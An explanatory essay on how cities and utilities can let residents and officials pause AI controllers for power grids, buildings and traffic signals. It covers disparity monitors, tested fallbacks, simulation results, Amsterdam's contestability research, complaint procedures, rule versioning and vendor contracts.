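The service keeps running during a pause, because the AI hands over to a fallback state that engineers have already tested. An engineer may act before all the evidence is in but has to log the stop for review. A board that imposes a hold must also require a plan to fix the problem and notify the public. Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can grant one at levels 2 and 3.

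The scheme covers systems that a city runs or contracts for. A town with an investor-owned electricity supplier would probably need the state commission to create the same powers. Mushkani doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days run out before anyone has fixed the problem. A town that adopts the scheme should decide this in advance. For example, it could require the AI to stay off until the board approves a restart.

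### Monitors and fallback states

Software tracks four measurements, which Mushkani calls monitors. He suggests default thresholds for illustration and expects each community to set its own.

| Monitor | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| Disparity ratio | 1.2 or more |
| Predicted rate of hazardous events | 1 in 10,000 per hour or more, which is about one every 14 months |
| Time without accessible service for a designated group | 30 minutes or more in 24 hours |
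| Service quality | Set separately for each service |

The disparity ratio is the one from the earlier examples, written so that it can also cover harms other than lost power:

*D* = (*h*₁ / *b*₁) / (*h*₂ / *b*₂)

Here *h* is the harm and *b* is a baseline, such as demand. The subscript 1 stands for the designated group and 2 for everyone else.

The ratio does not reflect the size of the losses. A group that loses 0.12 percent of its supply while everyone else loses 0.10 percent reaches the threshold of 1.2, and the ratio is undefined if nobody else loses anything. A utility should therefore pair the threshold with a minimum loss, and treat any loss above that minimum as a breach if it falls on one group alone.

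Each service has its own fallback. For electricity, neighborhoods take turns losing power, with a limit on how unequal the outages can be and exemptions for clinics and elevators. The grid follows a fixed list of responses without machine learning and keeps enough reserve to keep running if any one component fails. An occupied building stays between 20 and 24°C, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, and its heating stays on at night when vulnerable people are inside. Traffic signals return to fixed timing, with a walk phase in every cycle, a red light of at most 60 seconds for pedestrians, and priority for buses on chosen routes.

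### A guarantee that needs repair

Mushkani argues mathematically that if the fallback for power cuts keeps the disparity ratio at or below a cap in every time step, the ratio for the whole pause will also stay at or below the cap. This is not true in general, as a two-step example shows.

| | Afternoon | Evening | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's demand | 9 MWh | 1 MWh | 10 MWh |
| Group's loss | 5.4 MWh (60%) | 0 | 5.4 MWh (54%) |
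| Everyone else's demand | 10 MWh | 90 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Everyone else's loss | 5 MWh (50%) | 0 | 5 MWh (5%) |
| Disparity ratio | 1.2 | No cuts | 10.8 |

The fallback stays within the cap of 1.2 all day, yet the ratio for the day is 10.8, because the shortage came when the group needed most of its power and everyone else needed little. The result does hold if the two groups' demands stay in a fixed proportion to each other.

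Engineers can repair the guarantee by keeping running totals and capping the ratio over the whole period as well. Residents should choose that period, because it depends on what they think fairness requires. Both groups in the table lost about half their power while the shortage lasted, which someone could cite to defend the outcome. But if the worse-off group is a set of day centers for older people, it lost more than half of its day's service, while the shortage barely affected everyone else.

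The cap also limits how much worse the designated group can do than everyone else, but not how much better.

### Reviews before launch and after incidents

In the Deliberative Audit Method, participants first agree on roles, protected services and fallbacks. They then review past events using logs and maps to see who would have lost service under the new controller. Next, the controller runs in a shadow trial, where it can't operate any equipment. Staff can safely check the monitors, dashboards and alerts this way, but they can't learn how the grid or the public would respond to the controller's commands, because none are carried out.

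In a tabletop exercise, operators and community organizations rehearse an emergency, challenge one another's assumptions, and decide what counts as evidence and when to escalate. The city then approves or rejects the system and publishes its reasons, the thresholds and the fallbacks. A worksheet records any dissent, the legal basis for each threshold, and any conditions on a time-limited approval.

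After an incident, reviewers record which monitored value crossed its threshold, who acted, how long the fallback ran and whom the incident affected. They look for causes in the technology, the organization and the data, and track each correction until it is complete. The review is "blameless", meaning that it does not punish individuals, which should make engineers more willing to admit mistakes. A family that lost power may reasonably see a blameless review as a way for everyone to avoid responsibility, so claims for compensation need a separate procedure.

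### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the overrides in simulations of a power grid, a community center and a set of traffic signals. The power simulation covers one day in 15-minute steps and separates customers with medical or accessibility needs from everyone else. The first two rows of the table give his results, and the third is calculated from them.

| | Protected group's loss | Everyone else's loss | Disparity ratio |
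|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-minimizing controller | 49.72 MWh | 26.78 MWh | 5.61 |
| With the override | 14.22 MWh | 62.29 MWh | 0.69 |
| Equal shares | 19.0 MWh | 57.5 MWh | 1.0 |

The total cut is 76.51 MWh in every row. The losses and the ratio imply that everyone else needs about three times as much power as the protected group (5.61 × 26.78 / 49.72 ≈ 3.02). If both lost the same share of the power they need, the protected group would lose 76.51 / 4.02, or about 19.0 MWh.

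The override did more than equalize losses, since everyone else lost a share of their demand about 1.45 times as large as the protected group's. Residents might well want that for people with medical needs, but the cap did not require it. A ratio of 1.2 would have allowed the protected group to lose nearly 22 MWh. The group probably lost less because the fallback also reserves some lines for protected customers.

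In the community center, older people stayed until 10 p.m. on a cold day, but the software turned the heating down at 8. When staff told the system that the building was occupied, the two hours of discomfort disappeared and energy use rose by 77 kWh, or about 1 percent. If the same group meets every week, correcting the schedule would be better than using an override.

The traffic simulation used a grid of 16 intersections. The override cut the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and raised the average vehicle delay by 6.0 seconds, to 54.2. Buses also ran more regularly, and their average deviation from the planned spacing fell from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

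All the data were synthetic, and nobody has tried the scheme in a real city. Mushkani gave the power controller cost weights that disadvantaged the protected group, so the size of the improvement depends partly on how unfair he made the starting point. City staff and community leaders helped choose the monitors and fallbacks, but they did not endorse any of the thresholds.

The simulations also leave out the people who would use the right to override. In the power and traffic cases, the fallback takes over automatically when a monitored value crosses a threshold, without a decision by an official or board. The results are therefore evidence about the fallbacks, and they don't show whether people would use an override well. A controller with the same limits built in from the start might have done as well without an override, so the case for having one rests on harms that the controller's designers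 fail to foresee.

### Dangers of a pause, and possible safeguards

The proposal includes several safeguards against misuse and accidents. The study did not test them, so they are supported only by argument.

Pausing the controller without replacing it could endanger neighboring towns by forcing them to cut more power. Mushkani's main answer is to let an override start only a fallback that has already passed its safety tests. The override should also change only who loses power, while the grid operator decides how much to cut in total. The power simulation can't show whether this works, because it was designed to keep the total cut constant.

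If the disparity ratio rises above 1.2, falls while the fallback runs, and rises again when the AI returns, the system could switch back and forth all evening. Shadow trials should test for such oscillations, and a minimum running time for the fallback would prevent many of them.

Civic boards may also be too slow. A board that meets monthly cannot intervene in a three-hour power cut. An engineer can act within minutes, but only against an immediate risk, so a cut that is unfair but not dangerous has to wait for the city official. The scheme therefore needs an official on call at night. The board is better suited to dealing with patterns, such as one district repeatedly losing power during shortages.

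A powerful group might capture the board. The board must cite a monitor that has crossed its threshold, which makes it harder to grant an override as a favor, and published logs let outsiders check the citation. But a utility that calculates its own disparity ratio could report values that never cross the threshold, leaving the board no grounds to act. The board therefore needs the meter data and someone who can analyze them.

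Mushkani's 2026 thesis on AI for public spaces gives residents less power over a system that is already running than over a project that is just starting. Standing panels called deliberative cells can block a badly framed project at the start. Once a pilot is under way, they can only recommend suspending it, and the contract names a city office with the power to order the suspension. This limits the damage a captured panel can do, but in Arnstein's terms it moves residents from delegated power down to placation.

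People may also request overrides for their own advantage. Mushkani lists this as a problem that real deployments must solve, and his power simulation shows how it could arise. Even if the AI already shared cuts equally, the protected group would lose 19.0 MWh under the AI and 14.22 MWh under the fallback, so it would gain from every pause. The fallback should therefore use the same shares that residents agreed on for normal operation. If residents want the protected group to lose less, that rule belongs in the main specification too. Operators could also escape an AI system they dislike by ordering one four-hour stop after another. The log should count consecutive stops and refer them to the board after the second or third.

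Operators who rarely run the fallback may forget how. The proposal calls for training and regular drills with community observers. A paper exercise keeps the procedure familiar but probably does less for practical skill than running the real system without AI. A city could do that on a quiet day each month, accepting some extra vehicle delay or energy use, and should not rely in an emergency on a fallback it considers too risky to test this way.

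### Amsterdam's car chargers and camera cars

Amsterdam has experience with more ordinary ways of questioning automated public systems. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, draws on three cases there: electric car chargers, cars with cameras, and models that estimate fraud risk.

At the time of the charging study, about 450 of the city's 2,500 public charging stations adjusted their charging speed to the state of the grid, a mild form of load shedding. ElaadNL, the Dutch charging institute behind the *Transparent Charging Station*, believed that citizens could judge whether an algorithm was fair if they saw what it took into account and how it divided the power. Pitane Blue reported a live test of such a display at Raamplein, a square in Amsterdam, where shared cars got priority.

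Researchers later asked nine drivers to use a cardboard mock-up of a charger, with a tablet that listed the rules and their effect on charging speed. Most drivers did not mind the automation and found the explanations a nuisance. They reacted most strongly to the rule that shared cars charge faster than private ones, which is a value choice rather than a technical one. Several drivers mistook the rules for options they could select, and one who learned that they could not be selected questioned the point of the information. Most said they would look for a different charger if they disagreed with a decision.

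Utility customers usually can't do the same, so published settings help them little without a way to object. According to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory, a newer Amsterdam pilot that began in March 2025 lets drivers enter a departure time in an app. The operator then schedules charging around it. This gives drivers some control over their own sessions but no say over the shared rules.

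The city's camera cars read license plates to find drivers who have not paid for parking. Before anyone receives a fine, a person checks four photographs for a misread plate or an exception such as unloading. A fined driver can see the photographs on a website and appeal within six weeks. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes this appeal site as a good example of a complaint procedure built into the technology.

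They also made a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that detects trash and changes in response to complaints, and showed it to 17 civil servants who work with AI. The civil servants were broadly sympathetic but saw many obstacles. Wealthier neighborhoods already report stray trash more often and get better service as a result, which was one reason for trying automatic detection. A system that adapts to complaints could bring that inequality back. A successful pilot could also take three to five years to enter daily use, and one civil servant said colleagues handling freedom of information requests were two years behind.

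Alfrink and colleagues identify five ways disagreement can change a public system. Citizens can contest a single decision, the design of the software, or the policy behind it. The city can also use patterns across all the appeals to correct either the software or the policy. The researchers found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and on participation in design, and had done less to learn from appeals as a whole. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes later workshops in which 18 practitioners produced ten designs for systems that are easier to contest, though these were concepts rather than working services.

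### A complaint procedure for a utility

People who complain about a decision may want different things. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, in which a person accepts a decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one, from contestability, in which the person thinks the decision was wrong. A ventilator user who forgot to register needs recourse, which a form and a quick answer can provide. Someone whose oxygen concentrator is not on the list of protected equipment is contesting the list, and a form will help only if somebody has the power to change the list.

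In Amsterdam, a civil servant handles a complaint, an internal committee hears an objection, and the case can then go to an ombudsperson and finally a judge. A utility could use similar steps. Amsterdam's civil servants preferred a single telephone number for all problems, since residents can't be expected to know whether software caused theirs. To support that number, the utility needs staff who can look up which circuit lost power, for how long and under which rule.

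The utility should also compare complaints with its meter readings. If a district has lost a lot of power but hardly anyone there has complained, residents may not know how to complain or may expect no answer. Reviewing districts by measured loss as well as number of complaints keeps the most confident residents from setting the agenda.

Institutions often resist challenges to their AI systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes and describes organizations denying responsibility, playing down harm, claiming trade secrets and delaying promised changes. When people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their Medicaid care budgets, the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had never had a fair chance to contest the cuts. This led to a 2017 settlement requiring the state to replace the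 formula, but the state had still not fully complied by 2026.

Other disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In the quick cases that Pi and colleagues describe, the harm was immediate, its source was clear, and the institution had an easy alternative. The sample includes only disputes that attracted public attention, so it may not represent quieter ones. Still, it suggests that a tested fallback could also help resolve disputes, because a utility that can run safely without its AI has less reason to fight complaints about the AI.

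### When to revise, and who may propose it

A specification needs a way to change even when nobody complains. Amsterdam's civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that a newly elected council changes policy, but that there is no routine for updating the software that carries out the old policy. A controller can therefore keep applying the previous council's priorities after voters have replaced it.

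In his thesis, Mushkani recommends reviews on fixed dates, with additional reviews when the population or the way people use a place changes, the quality or coverage of the data drops, complaints cluster, new policy is introduced, or disagreement persists. Using a system for a new purpose requires new approval. For a utility, repeated overrides should also trigger a review, because if the fallback has to take over in every cold spell, the specification is wrong for cold weather.

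Frequent rule changes make it harder for households to plan, as Boston's school district learned, and those with medical equipment or irregular shifts need to know what to expect. One reasonable compromise is to hold a main review each year, well before the season when shortages are most likely, and correct errors through faster procedures. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Change | Who may propose it | Who approves it | When it takes effect |
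|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact, such as a clinic missing from the register | Anyone | Duty staff, with a later check | The same day |
| Change a number, such as the disparity cap | Any resident, the panel, the utility, the vendor | The residents' panel and the governing body | After a rerun of past shortages |
| Change a norm, such as which medical needs count | The same people, and regulators | The governing body, and any wider body that sets a minimum | At the annual review |
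| Retrain or replace the software | The utility or the vendor | The utility's engineers, and the panel if losses move between groups | After tests and a shadow trial |

In a shortage, a stronger protection for one group means a larger cut for another. The rules for revising the system should therefore not simply make protections easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. The people who would bear the larger cut should have a say in either kind of change.

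### Keeping a record of versions

Mushkani proposes storing the thresholds, roles, time limits and fallbacks in a version-controlled file that the software reads, so that nobody can change a limit without leaving a record. If a utility lowers its disparity cap from 1.3 to 1.2, for example, the new version should record the date, the old and new values, who proposed and approved the change, the evidence, any dissent and the next review date. It should also cite the resident's words or the norm that the cap is based on.

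The record of every power cut should include the version number of the rules in force at the time. Otherwise, a resident who complains in March about a cut in January may get an answer based on rules that the utility adopted in February. Keeping old versions also lets engineers simulate the January shortage under both sets of rules and show who would have gained or lost.

A learned controller needs more than this, because retraining can change who loses power even when every written threshold stays the same. The utility should give each trained model its own version number, record its training data, run it on the same set of past shortages, and have it approved separately before using it.

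### Contracts that block revision

A residents' panel may approve a new rule and then learn that only the vendor can change the software. Amsterdam's contracts typically run for three years. When the city learned during a contract that responsible use required something new, such as more transparency, it had to wait for the next tender. Some purchasing managers also thought they were buying a service and neglected to set conditions on the technology behind it.

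A city has the most control over software it builds itself, but few utilities could build a whole controller. In one Amsterdam project, the city decided what to outsource mainly by how often it expected the law to change. A utility can apply the same test to each part of a system. It could buy the optimizer, which rarely needs to change, and keep the thresholds, weights and protected lists in a file that its own staff can edit.

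Mushkani's thesis suggests contract terms for public-space AI, most of which would suit a utility. Adapted to a controller, they would require the vendor to:

- give the city and independent auditors access to the logs, data, models and past versions, including those of important subcontractors;
- state in advance what updates, audits and retraining will cost;
- accept a pause or a return to an earlier version under agreed conditions;
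- obtain new approval before using the system or its data for another purpose;
- help to retire the system and its data when the contract ends.

He also ties each required document to a named officer and a remedy, so a missing or outdated record has consequences under the contract. Otherwise, a vendor could promise access and then take months to provide it.

Vendors can fairly object that they can't promise the controller will remain safe if customers can change any setting, and that they may be blamed for failures they did not cause. The contract can address this by listing a tested range for each setting. For example, the utility could move the disparity cap anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5 at no charge, and pay an agreed price for new tests if it wanted a value outside that range. Residents should see the ranges before the utility signs, because a range that is too narrow effectively fixes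 the setting for the length of the contract.
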